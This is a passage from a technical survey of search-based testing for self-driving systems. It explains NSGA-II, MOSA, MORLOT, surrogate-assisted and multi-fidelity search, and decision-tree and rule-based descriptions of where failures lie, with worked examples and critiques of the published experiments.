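It measures this with the crowding distance. Suppose we add two tests, E (0.5 m, 1.2 m/s) and F (0.7 m, 2.0 m/s), and the population has room for three. The first front now consists of A, E, F and B, in order of distance, so the algorithm must drop one. For each test, it takes the gap between the test's two neighbours on each score, divides it by the full range of that score in the front, and adds up the results. In this front, the distances span 0.5 m and the speeds span 1.5 m/s.

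- E lies between A and F, so its crowding distance is (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.5 + (2.0 − 1.0) / 1.5 = 1.27.
- F lies between E and B, so its crowding distance is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 + (2.5 − 1.2) / 1.5 = 1.67.
- A and B are at the ends, so they count as infinitely far from their neighbours and always stay.

The next population is therefore A, F and B. The algorithm chooses parents by the same two rules, comparing candidates first by front and then by crowding distance.

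A test can be in the first front without failing. If a failure requires a distance below 0.5 m at more than 2 m/s, none of the six tests fails, although a combination of A and B might. If a failure requires only a distance below 1 m at more than 0.7 m/s, D also fails, but NSGA-II discards it because A is worse. This preference for extremes is one reason the search can leave much of a failure region unexplored.

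NSGA-II has been popular in driving research. Riccio and Tonella used it to generate pairs of very similar roads, where the car handles one but not the other, and Calò and colleagues used it to look for avoidable collisions. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues combined it with decision trees that narrow the search to risky regions. Other groups give higher scores to tests that differ from earlier ones.

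### Many requirements at once

A driving system has to satisfy far more than two requirements. If a tester scores each requirement separately, NSGA-II becomes less able to rank tests as the number of scores grows. For two tests whose scores are independent of each other, the probability that one is more dangerous than the other on all m scores is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. That is one in two for two scores, one in 32 for six and about one in 67 million for 27. With so many scores, almost every test lands in the first front, so the sorting no longer separates good tests from bad ones.

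A tester with six requirements usually wants six tests, each clearly violating one requirement. NSGA-II instead searches for compromises, such as a test in which the car drifts slightly in its lane, comes fairly close to a pedestrian and arrives a little late.

MOSA, the "many-objective sorting algorithm", pursues each requirement separately. Annibale Panichella, Fitsum Kifetew and Paolo Tonella published it in 2015 for ordinary programs, where the aim is to execute every branch of the code. MOSA keeps a list of the requirements that no test has violated yet. For each one, it favours the test that has come closest to a violation, even if that test does badly on everything else. When a test violates a requirement, MOSA stores the test in an archive, removes the requirement from the list and uses the remaining runs for the others.

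Suppose one test brings the car within 0.3 m of a pedestrian while it stays in the middle of its lane, and another pushes it 0.9 m off centre on an empty road. MOSA keeps both because each is the best so far for a different requirement. Once a test has hit the pedestrian, the algorithm stops favouring tests that bring the car close to pedestrians.

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues introduced FITEST in 2018 to find failures in which several functions of a self-driving car interfere with one another. It works in the same way as MOSA, but shrinks its population as its tests cover more requirements. Once 20 of 27 requirements are covered, for example, FITEST keeps seven tests per generation, while MOSA still keeps 27. FITEST therefore gets through more generations in the same time, but its population is less varied.

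### Twenty-seven points on a driver's face

In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared these algorithms in a component-level test. They tested a network from IEE, a supplier of systems that detect whether a driver is watching the road. The network takes a 256-by-256-pixel image and predicts the positions of 27 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes.

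The network's mean error on 2,738 synthetic test images was 1.8% of the size of the face, well under the 5% that IEE considers severe. The mean can be low even when one point is often wrong, so the study set a separate goal for each point: find an image in which the error for that point is at least 5%.

The search varied only the three angles of the head, each from −30° to +30°, and the choice among ten 3D faces. IEE's simulator took about six seconds to produce each image with the correct positions. Each algorithm ran for two hours, enough for about 1,200 images, and the researchers repeated every search 20 times.

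Random search found severe errors for 41% of the points on average, or about 11 of the 27. MOSA, FITEST and a modified version of each averaged more than 93%, or at least 25 points. Every MOSA search found severe errors for more points than any random search did. MOSA also outperformed FITEST, with an effect size of 0.84, so FITEST's shrinking population was a net disadvantage here. The sizes of the errors they found did not differ significantly.

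The 93% figure is not a failure rate, because some points are in shadow and cannot be located. Ul Haq and colleagues stress that many of the severe errors are unavoidable and should not count as failures.

The random search baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. According to the paper, random search generated a new set of 27 images in each round and kept the best set, while MOSA's archive collected the best image for each point from the entire search. If random search had no such archive, its result comes from the best of some 44 sets, and it discarded useful images from the others. Part of the gap between 41% and 93% would then come from the archive, which is easy to add to random search.

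### Changing the weather during a run

The searches described so far fix all the conditions before a run begins. But fog can thicken and the vehicle ahead can brake during a drive. A test that includes such changes is a long sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is enormous.

MORLOT, introduced in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022), builds the sequence during the run. It combines the list of uncovered requirements from MOSA with reinforcement learning. Adaptive stress testing had already used reinforcement learning to provoke collisions, but with one goal at a time.

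At each step of the simulation, MORLOT reads 19 numbers: the positions, speeds and accelerations of the tested car and the vehicle in front, the direction and speed of a pedestrian, and the rain, fog and light. It then takes one of 17 small actions, such as changing the throttle of the vehicle in front by 0.1, its steering by 0.01, or the fog by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. It can also alter the rain, the light or the pedestrian's movement, or do nothing.

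The reward for most requirements is 1/d, where d is the remaining distance to a violation on a scale from 0 to 1. An actual violation earns 1,000,000. MORLOT stores what it learns in one table per requirement. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward for taking action a in situation s, and the program updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

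Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The learning rate α is 0.01, and γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. If an entry is 0, the reward is 5 and the best entry for the new situation is 20, the entry becomes 0.01 × (5 + 0.9 × 20) = 0.23.

To choose an action, MORLOT picks the uncovered requirement with the highest reward in the previous step and follows that requirement's table. It also takes random actions to explore, and their share falls from 100% to 10% over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour search.

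The system under test was TransFuser, an end-to-end network that combines camera and lidar data and was then the highest-ranked publicly available system in CARLA's public competition. It had to stay in its lane, avoid vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, arrive on time and obey traffic lights. MORLOT, MOSA, FITEST and random search each had ten four-hour searches on each of three roads. The paper's counts give these averages for the number of requirements violated per search, out of six:

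| Road | Random | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Left turn | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Right turn | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

MORLOT was significantly better than the other three on every road. MOSA and FITEST, which had done well on faces, did not beat random search on any road. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space, since MOSA and FITEST had to fix up to 2,500 steps in advance. The four-hour limit probably made their results worse, because at five minutes per simulation it allows about 48 runs. With a population of six, that is about eight generations, including the random one at the start.

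### Why the advantage disappeared

Most of MORLOT's lead came from collisions with the vehicle in front, which it caused in 22 of its 30 searches. Random search caused none. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Luca Giamattei, Matteo Biagiola and colleagues traced this difference to a setting in the published code.

With the setting in its default position, the program detected collisions for random search only from the distance between two objects, which had to reach zero. In most collisions, the simulator's collision sensor went off while this distance was still slightly above zero, so the program did not count them. MORLOT did not have this problem, because its code set the distance to the threshold whenever the sensor went off. The replication gave random search the sensors too and ran each method 20 times per road. These are the average numbers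 of violations per search:

| Road | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random search found an average of 9.2 collisions with the vehicle in front per search on the left-turn road. Like random search, MOSA and FITEST had found no such collisions in the original experiment, so the sensor setting may have affected them too. The replication did not include them, so how they would compare with MORLOT under the same setting is unknown.

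Giamattei and colleagues also explain why MORLOT learned so little. The program treated two situations as different if any of the 19 numbers differed slightly, so its tables gained a new row at almost every step. An entry helps only when the same situation comes up again, which rarely happened. MORLOT also wasted much of its time trying to cause collisions with fixed objects such as traffic signs. It kept earning high rewards for this because the car often passed near such objects, but no method ever caused one of these collisions.

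They then tried the simpler goal of finding collisions with the vehicle in front, and replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q and can treat similar situations alike. On the straight and right-turn roads, the DQN found about twice as many collisions as random search in the same four hours. On the left-turn road, it found significantly fewer than random search.

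The difference comes from the reward. The DQN learned to steer the vehicle in front to one side, which shortened the distance to the tested car. On the straight and right-turn roads, this made the vehicle crash into roadside obstacles with its tail still in the lane, and TransFuser drove into it. On the left-turn road, the same steering shortened the distance without causing many collisions. Random search did better there because only 4 of the 17 actions affect the vehicle in front and random changes in steering tend to cancel out, so the vehicle mostly went straight ahead and hit an obstacle at the start of the bend.

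Such crashes are real failures of TransFuser, which did not stop for a vehicle blocking part of its lane, but the traffic scenes are strange. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers, including the one on MORLOT, to 21 practitioners at a car manufacturer. The practitioners found MORLOT's scenarios difficult to interpret, warned that a search guided only by violated requirements may produce unrealistic scenarios, and asked for additional constraints. They had seen the method presented but had not used it, though the details of the experiment support their concern. For example, fog can go from none to its maximum in 40 steps, in a run of up to 2,500.

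### Recent comparisons at equal budget

Most newer studies have found that guided search beats random testing, though by widely varying margins. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched for inputs on which a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, makes large errors. Each method could try 64 of 12,016 candidates. Random search reached the failure threshold in 10.9% of its attempts, compared with 40.6% for a standard method that uses a surrogate model and 54.7% for the paper's own method. The difference between the two guided methods was not statistically significant on this measure.

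*TESTNAV* (2026) searched for combinations of input disturbances that greatly reduce a system's performance while changing the input little. It ranked them by Pareto front and crowding distance, as NSGA-II does. On a measure of how quickly each method finds the whole Pareto front, it scored 0.704, compared with 0.510 for random search. A greedy search, which always moves to the neighbouring combination with the best single score, did little better than random search, at 0.557. The paper reports an advantage for Pareto ranking only where the front is broad.

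For driving decisions, Humeniuk and colleagues also tested two ways to combine reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm. Finishing the learning before the genetic algorithm began produced about 20% more distinct types of failure than running the two side by side.

These three studies use different systems and scores, so they do not show which algorithm is best for driving systems in general. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study asked for a common framework for comparing the methods.

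### The driving systems under test

Some of the systems in this research are now mainly of historical interest. The Udacity networks only predict a steering angle, and MORLOT tested the first version of TransFuser, from 2021. However, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) still tested TransFuser, along with InterFuser, another end-to-end system that combines camera and lidar data. InterFuser also outputs intermediate results, such as its planned path and the traffic signals it has detected, so a tester can see more of what went wrong. Researchers still test modular systems too, such as Baidu's Apollo in Chen and colleagues' search for collisions.

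Practitioners at the car manufacturer rated twelve open questions about testing. They rated two highest, how a change to end-to-end design affects testing and how to argue that the tests of an end-to-end system are complete. Of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues selected in response, 16 proposed ways to generate critical scenarios, and eight of those relied mainly on search or constraints. One of the eight, CoCoMagic, evolves a population of scenarios together with a population of changes to them, to find combinations in which a new version of a system behaves worse than the old one. The practitioners thought it could help them check software updates. They had more trouble with methods that need to change scenarios freely, because many of their scenarios are recordings they can't easily modify.

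Testing methods are hard to compare when they run on different simulators. Two well-known search tools, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, run on LGSVL, which its developer has discontinued. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) addresses this problem with a shared platform built on CARLA. The platform includes five testing methods and 12 driving systems, which are modular, end-to-end or based on vision-language models (models that process images and text together).

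Drivora describes every scenario with the same basic parameters, such as the routes and start times of vehicles and pedestrians, the weather and traffic-light timing. Its search is the usual evolutionary loop, and a tester can replace any part of it. The tests within a generation are independent, so the platform runs them in parallel. The number of tests per hour therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of simulators. At five minutes per run, a generation of 40 tests would take about 25 minutes on eight simulators instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes on one.

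In one failure, a vision-language system mistook a speed limit sign for a stop sign and did not move. In another, three cars running the same software stood still, blocking one another, which a test with a single self-driving car could not have revealed. Cheng and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations and have not yet compared the methods systematically across the 12 systems.

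## Cutting the number of expensive simulations

A search that runs 1,000 five-minute simulations takes about 83 hours. If 200 runs could find the same failures, it would take about 17 hours. Most tests a search tries cause no failure, so researchers look for ways to recognise these without a full simulation.

### Predicting the result of a run

A surrogate model f̂ is trained on past simulations to predict the simulator's score f(x), such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian, from the input x. The search algorithm can compute f̂ for thousands of new inputs in less time than one simulation takes. It then simulates only the most promising ones, adds their true scores to the data and retrains the surrogate, which improves the predictions for inputs near those being searched.

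A surrogate's errors can waste simulations or hide failures. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 m from a pedestrian. If the surrogate predicts 0.4 m for an input and the simulator returns 2.5 m, the run is wasted, but the true value goes into the training data. If the surrogate predicts 2.5 m when the simulator would have returned 0.4 m, the algorithm drops the input without simulating it, so the failure stays hidden and the surrogate's error goes uncorrected. A tester therefore needs to know how far off each prediction may be.

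### Neural networks with NSGA-II

In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues added surrogates to NSGA-II to search for failures in PeVi, a pedestrian warning system. Each Prescan simulation took about two minutes.

The search varied only the properties of the car and the pedestrian, because testers had to set Prescan's other ODD factors by hand, such as weather, light and road type. It minimised three scores: the distance between the car and the pedestrian, the time to collision, and the pedestrian's distance from the most urgent warning zone in front of the car.

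Before the search, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues simulated 1,000 widely spread inputs and trained one neural network to predict each score. On runs held back from training, the networks explained 99%, 84% and 89% of the variation in the scores. The researchers used the errors on those runs to set a margin ε, so that the true score should lie within ε of the prediction f̂ 95% of the time. Each prediction has an optimistic value, f̂ − ε, which is closer to a failure, and a pessimistic value, f̂ + ε.

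In a simplified example with invented numbers, distance is the only score and the population holds two tests. Two old tests have simulated distances of 2.0 and 3.0 m. Two new tests have predicted distances of 1.2 and 2.8 m, with a margin of 0.5 m.

1. The algorithm ranks all four tests, using optimistic values for the new ones: 0.7, 2.0, 2.3 and 3.0 m. The top test has not been simulated, so the algorithm needs a simulation.
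2. It simulates the new test with the lowest pessimistic value, 1.7 m. The simulator returns 1.4 m, and the test enters the next population.
3. The old test at 2.0 m now beats even the optimistic 2.3 m of the other new test. It takes the second place, and the algorithm drops the other new test without simulating it.

The algorithm simulates every test it keeps, so it catches any false alarm. It can still drop a dangerous test if the true score is lower than the optimistic one, which should happen for 2.5% of predictions. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues conclude that a generation has a 97.5% probability of matching plain NSGA-II exactly. But that figure applies to a single prediction, and ten new tests with three scores each need 30 predictions. If the errors were independent, all 30 would stay within the margin only about 47% of the time, although many of the exceptions would not change which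 tests are kept.

The surrogates reduced the number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. Over 40 searches of 150 minutes each, they gave better results on average than plain NSGA-II, but the difference was not statistically significant. The worst search with surrogates did much better than the worst one without, which matters to a tester who has time for only one search.

The 1,000 simulations used to train the surrogate networks took about 33 hours. A 150-minute search has time for about 75 simulations, and with the surrogates it achieves what would otherwise take about 95. At 20 simulations saved per search, it would take 50 searches to save as many as the training used. The networks also stayed fixed during the search, so they did not learn from the new simulations.

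### SAMOTA's global and local surrogates

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, retrain their surrogates throughout the search. Their method, SAMOTA, builds on MOSA, which pursues each safety requirement separately. It alternates between a global search of the whole space and a local search around the best tests so far:

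1. SAMOTA simulates a few varied tests and stores the results in a database.
2. For each requirement that no test has violated yet, it trains a global surrogate on the whole database. A genetic algorithm then runs for many generations on predictions alone.
3. For each of these requirements, SAMOTA simulates the test with the worst predicted violation and the test with the most uncertain prediction. With six requirements, that means at most 12 simulations.
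4. It takes the best 20% of the simulated tests for each remaining requirement, groups similar ones into clusters and trains a local surrogate on each cluster. A second genetic algorithm finds the best predicted test for each cluster, and SAMOTA simulates it.
5. It adds the results to the database and returns to step 2.

Each global surrogate combines three models: a polynomial, a radial basis function network (a small neural network) and a Gaussian process. A model with training error eᵢ gets the weight (E − eᵢ) / 2E, where E is the sum of the three errors. Errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give weights of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. If the models predict violations of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, the combined prediction is about 0.56. The uncertainty is the largest difference between any two models' predictions, which is 0.4 here.

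The clusters matter because good tests can lie far apart in the search space, and one model fitted to all of them may be inaccurate in each area. Ul Haq and colleagues tested three types of model with and without clusters. The clusters gave significantly better results for all three, with effect sizes from 0.76 to 0.90.

The system under test was Pylot, an open modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator, where each run took five to ten minutes. The search varied the road, traffic, pedestrian density, time of day and weather. Pylot had to meet six requirements, such as staying in its lane and obeying traffic lights. Each method ran 20 two-hour searches.

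MOSA and FITEST completed about five generations per search and did not significantly outperform random search. SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations, nearly all of them using predictions instead of simulations, and violated significantly more requirements than the other three methods, with effect sizes from 0.74 to 0.82.

When SAMOTA started without past runs, it was slower than MOSA for the first 40 minutes because its surrogates were still inaccurate. Starting from a database of 587 runs removed this delay but made no significant difference after two hours. Those runs would take 49 hours at five minutes each, so such a database is useful mainly if it already exists from earlier tests.

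The method also needs a fairly short list of factors. In their later work on MORLOT, Ul Haq and colleagues left SAMOTA out of the comparison because a test could contain 2,500 actions, and they thought it unrealistic to expect accurate surrogates for such long inputs.

### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

A Gaussian process, also known as Kriging, predicts a score μ(x) for an input x and gives a standard deviation σ(x) that measures the prediction's uncertainty. It assumes that similar inputs give similar scores. A common choice for the correlation between two scores is ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

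Before the first run, every input has the same predicted score m and standard deviation s. After one run with the score y, the values for an input at distance d become:

μ = m + ρ(y − m), σ = s√(1 − ρ²)

With more runs, the calculation uses the correlations between all of them.

Suppose the only factor is when a pedestrian starts walking, with m = 4 m, s = 2 m and ℓ = 1 s. A run with a start time of 2.0 s gave a smallest distance of 1.0 m. The tester can now try 2.5 s or 5.0 s.

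| Start time | μ | σ | μ − σ | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 1.35 m | 0.94 m | 0.41 m | −1.47 m |
| 5.0 s | 3.97 m | 2.00 m | 1.97 m | −2.03 m |

Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to choose each run. A common rule is to simulate the input with the lowest μ(x) − κσ(x), where the tester sets κ. With κ = 1, the rule picks 2.5 s, which is close to the dangerous run, and with κ = 3 it picks 5.0 s, where little is known. The result can be negative, which is impossible for a distance, but the rule uses it only to rank inputs. After the simulation, the tester updates the model and applies the rule again.

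Another rule, expected improvement, needs no κ. It calculates the average amount by which a run would beat the best score so far, counting outcomes that don't beat it as zero. This average is about 0.2 m for 2.5 s and 0.06 m for 5.0 s, so this rule also stays close to the dangerous run.

Neural networks can violate the assumption that scores vary smoothly. A detector may find a pedestrian at one sun angle and miss the same pedestrian when the sun is one degree lower. If the failure region is much narrower than the length scale ℓ, it can lie between two passing runs, where the surrogate model's uncertainty is low. Standard Bayesian optimisation also searches for the single worst score, while a tester usually wants to find several kinds of failure.

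### Mixing cheap and detailed simulators

A tester can also replace some of the detailed simulations with simpler ones. The simpler simulator usually gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users instead of sensor data, and calculates the car's movement with a simpler model. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) predict whether the two simulators would give a scenario the same pass or fail result. They argue that this agreement is easier to learn than the behaviour of the whole driving system.

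During the search, a classifier estimates the probability that the two simulators will agree on each new scenario. It was trained beforehand on 592 scenarios run in both. If the probability is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the faster simulator, and otherwise in the more detailed one. For an emergency braking scenario, the classifier looks up the seven most similar scenarios in the training data. If all seven have equal weight, agreement in six gives a probability of 0.86 and the faster simulator is used, while agreement in five gives 0.71 and the detailed one is used.

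The experiments covered two scenarios with Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and one with the motion planner FrenetiX. The less detailed simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones. Each method ran six times per scenario, with equal time for all methods. The table shows the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Scenario | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
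|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as detailed simulation alone and used 31.4% fewer detailed runs. In the cut-in scenario, the surrogate did worse than detailed simulation alone, even though it let the search evaluate 825 tests instead of 320. In the braking scenario, the surrogate found more failures than detailed simulation alone, but they were less varied, covering 11% of the groups into which Sorokin and colleagues sorted all the failures, compared with 60% for detailed simulation and 94% for SimFusion.

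To see how much the classifier contributes, Sorokin and colleagues also chose the simulator at random. SimFusion found 22% more failures than random choice in the lane-change scenario. Random choice therefore found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as detailed simulation alone, so most of the gain comes from mixing the simulators rather than from the classifier. The time saved explains only part of this gain, since SimFusion ran 410 tests instead of 360 in the braking scenario. They suggest that each simulator leads the search to different parts of the space.

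Like a surrogate, the less detailed simulator can miss failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed there and reran them in the detailed simulator. In the braking scenario 20% failed, and in the lane change 16% did.

Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, while one search in each of its two scenarios takes 5.5 hours in total. Spreading the collection time over six searches raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate. A tester who plans only one search would gain much less.

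According to Sorokin and colleagues, another recent method, MFBO-Drive, uses Bayesian optimisation to choose both the next scenario and the level of detail for simulating it.

### Searching around near misses

A drive without a collision may still contain a moment when one nearly happened. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents Foresee, a tool that looks for failures around such moments instead of simulating whole new drives:

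1. Foresee goes through the record of a collision-free drive and lists the vehicles that came within 10 m of the car and the pedestrians within 50 m.
2. It checks whether their paths crossed the car's path, or whether the car would have come within 2 m of them with a slightly different speed or turning rate. It then ranks these moments by risk.
3. It cuts out the ten seconds around each of the riskiest moments, up to four per drive.
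4. It makes four variants of each clip by replacing the closest road user with a similar one or changing the closest vehicle's steering, and simulates them.

A ten-second clip took about 30 seconds to simulate, because cars sometimes waited at traffic lights or got stuck.

The study tested InterFuser and TransFuser on 120 routes through one CARLA town in sunny weather, excluding routes on which a system failed from the start. The five scenarios were road users crossing in front of the car, an obstacle after a turn, vehicles running a red light, a left turn across traffic, and a right turn into traffic. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions.

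| System | Random moments | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| TransFuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 53.3 | 88.3 | 122.0 |

Based on these totals, the paper claims that Foresee exposes 128.70% more failures than a random approach and 38.09% more than a failure predictor. The random approach uses the same clips and changes as Foresee and picks only the moments at random. The failure predictor, SelfOracle, is a neural network that learns to reproduce camera images and treats a moment as risky if it reproduces the image badly. Most of the gain comes from InterFuser. On TransFuser, Foresee's lead over random moments was very small in statistical terms.

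For InterFuser, the study also tried every second of every drive. This took 66.5 hours and found 233 collisions. Foresee found 94 of them (40%) in 6.4 hours, about a tenth of the time.

About 90 of Foresee's 122 collisions were side impacts with other vehicles. The steering changes could take any value the simulator allows, so a neighbouring car may have swerved into the tested car without leaving any system time to react. Foresee checks that a replacement vehicle fits in the available space, but not that the tested car could have avoided the collision.

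In a separate test, the study replayed clips in heavy cloud, fog and rain without changing any other vehicle. InterFuser had 36 collisions and TransFuser 10.

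## Describing where failures lie

A search can produce hundreds of failing tests, but each one covers only a single combination of conditions. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a bend with a radius of 20 m at 55 km/h in heavy rain and hits a pedestrian. To repair the system or restrict its ODD, engineers need to know whether it would also fail in dry weather, on a gentler bend or at 35 km/h, which they cannot learn from this test alone.

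A description of the failures has to distinguish them from the passing tests. Comparing only the failures with one another is not enough. Most of them may have taken place in rain simply because the search ran most of its tests there. Researchers have made this distinction using rules that give a range for each factor, pairs of similar tests in which one passes and the other fails, and maps of the worst result for each combination of features.

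### Rules from a decision tree

In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues combined NSGA-II with a decision tree to create NSGAII-DT. They tried it on an automated emergency braking system in Prescan. In this system, a sensor measures the position and speed of objects, a camera component decides whether an object is a pedestrian, and a controller applies the brakes.

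Each scenario has nine parameters. Precipitation, fog, visibility and the shape of the road stay fixed during a run. The other five are the car's initial speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. The fixed parameters alone allow 11,242 combinations, and each run takes about 1.2 minutes.

A run counts as critical if the pedestrian comes within 50 cm of the camera's field of view, the system is more than 50% certain that it has detected a pedestrian, and the car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. The criterion therefore excludes crashes in which the system misses the pedestrian completely, however hard the impact. Fog that hides the pedestrian from the camera could make a scenario look safer, and a description of the critical runs could omit fog.

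A decision tree divides the tests into groups by splitting on one parameter at a time. The CART algorithm, which builds the trees here, selects the split that makes the results within each group most uniform. Its usual measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of critical tests in a group. The impurity is 0 if all the tests in the group have the same result and 0.5 if half of them are critical.

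In one of the trees, 21% of 1,200 scenarios were critical, which gives an impurity of 0.33. The first question separated bends with a radius of 10 to 40 m, where 41% of 564 scenarios were critical, from straight roads, slopes and the tightest bends, where 2% of 636 were. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.25, about a quarter lower than before the split. Further questions about the pedestrian's speed and direction led to a group of 230 scenarios, 69% of them critical.

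NSGAII-DT uses these groups to direct the search:

1. It starts with 100 varied scenarios and runs NSGA-II for five generations on the whole search space.
2. It builds a tree from all the simulated scenarios, including those that passed.
3. It treats every final group in which more than half of the scenarios are critical as a critical region.
4. It runs NSGA-II for five generations inside each region, adds the results to the data and builds a new tree. It skips regions where at least 95% of the scenarios are already critical, since there is little left to learn there.

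The method repeats steps 3 and 4 until its time runs out. A 24-hour search produced five to seven trees. Building the trees requires no additional simulations because they reuse the search results.

Over 15 searches, NSGA-II alone found 411 distinct critical scenarios and NSGAII-DT found 731, which is 78% more. However, two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in even one fixed parameter, and visibility alone has 30 possible values, so NSGAII-DT did not necessarily find 78% more kinds of failure.

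The critical regions also became more specific. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues calculate a region's size by multiplying the fractions of each parameter's range that the region keeps. A region that keeps half the range of five parameters, for example, covers 1/32 of the search space, or about 3%. The average size fell from 17.2% for the first trees to 3.5% for the last. The table compares one learned region with the values the search could try on any bend.

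| Parameter | Learned region | Allowed on any bend |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the bend | 15 to 40 m | 5 to 40 m |
| Car's speed | above 36 km/h | 1 to 90 km/h |
| Pedestrian's speed | below 6.1 km/h | 1 to 18 km/h |
| Pedestrian's start, x | 32 to 36 | 32 to 50 |
| Pedestrian's start, y | 50 to 76 | 50 to 76 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 120° to 250° | 120° to 250° |

The last two rows add no information, because the region keeps the full range that the testers set for bends. Those ranges also make it harder to judge the effect of the bend itself. On straight roads, y runs from 24 to 36, so no test places a pedestrian at the same point on a straight road and on a bend. The road's shape and the pedestrian's position therefore always change together, which is partly unavoidable because the pedestrian has to start near the road.

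Three senior engineers at IEE, the supplier that took part in the study, found the regions plausible. A pedestrian on a bend enters the camera's view late, which leaves little time to brake. From the regions, the engineers identified two possible improvements, a camera with a wider view or a warning to slow down. An unexpected description can also expose a mistake in the test. In early results, bends did not appear in any critical region. The researchers traced this to an error in the system's time-to-collision output, which had caused some collisions to count as non-critical.

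The final trees correctly classified 77% of all scenarios and 89% of the critical ones, but the algorithm had built the trees from these same scenarios. NSGA-II had also generated the scenarios while searching for failures, so a region in which 69% of them are critical may have a much lower failure rate when sampled at random. Simulating 100 random scenarios from a region would take two hours and would estimate that rate, but the study did not do this.

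Trees also describe some failure regions badly. A pedestrian 5 m from the car's path who walks at 1 m/s is in danger from a car 50 m away that travels at 10 m/s, because both arrive after 5 s. If the pedestrian walks at 2 m/s, the danger comes from a car travelling at 20 m/s. On a graph of the two speeds, these collisions lie along a diagonal. Each question in the tree concerns only one parameter, so the tree must approximate the diagonal with a staircase of rectangles that also contain passing tests.

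### Rules for failures on real images

A decision tree can sort simulated scenarios because the tester knows the parameters of each one, but real photographs don't come with such parameters. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with SEDE, a method that uses a simulator to recreate failures found on real images and then learns rules from the simulator's settings. SEDE is designed for networks that monitor a driver's face. Two of the networks in the study sort head poses into nine classes, and a third locates 27 points on the face.

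SEDE begins with the real images on which a network failed:

1. It calculates a heatmap for each image, which records how much each neuron in one layer contributed to the output. It then groups images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that they have the same cause of failure. This gave 31 groups for the three networks.
2. For each group, a genetic algorithm generates simulator images with similar heatmaps. It measures the distance from an image's heatmap to that of the most central image in the group and divides it by the group's radius. An image with a result of 1 or less belongs to the group.
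3. Once the images belong to the group, the algorithm makes their settings as different as possible. Otherwise they might all happen to show people with blue eyes, and eye colour would end up in the rules.
4. A second search finds a failing image close to each of these images, and a third finds a passing image close to each failing one.
5. A program called PART compares the settings of the failing and passing images and produces a list of rules.

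In one example, the network fails if the head turns more than about 50° to the side and succeeds if it turns less than about 13°. Between those angles, it fails only if the head also tilts by more than 60°. The close pairs from step 4 help PART to place these limits accurately, but they also cause it to leave out conditions that all the failing and passing images share, such as a person looking upwards. SEDE therefore adds the range of each missing setting afterwards.

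To check the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images for each learned region, drawing the settings at random from the ranges in that region's rules. They then compared the networks' accuracy on these images with their accuracy on random images from the simulator's whole range.

| Network | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy in the learned regions |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
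| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

In the worst region, accuracy dropped by about 80 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 25 of 26 regions. Because the images were new, these results are better evidence than the fit of the trees in NSGAII-DT. The regions vary a lot in usefulness, though. In one, the network still handled 79.8% of images correctly, so the rules there have not isolated a cause.

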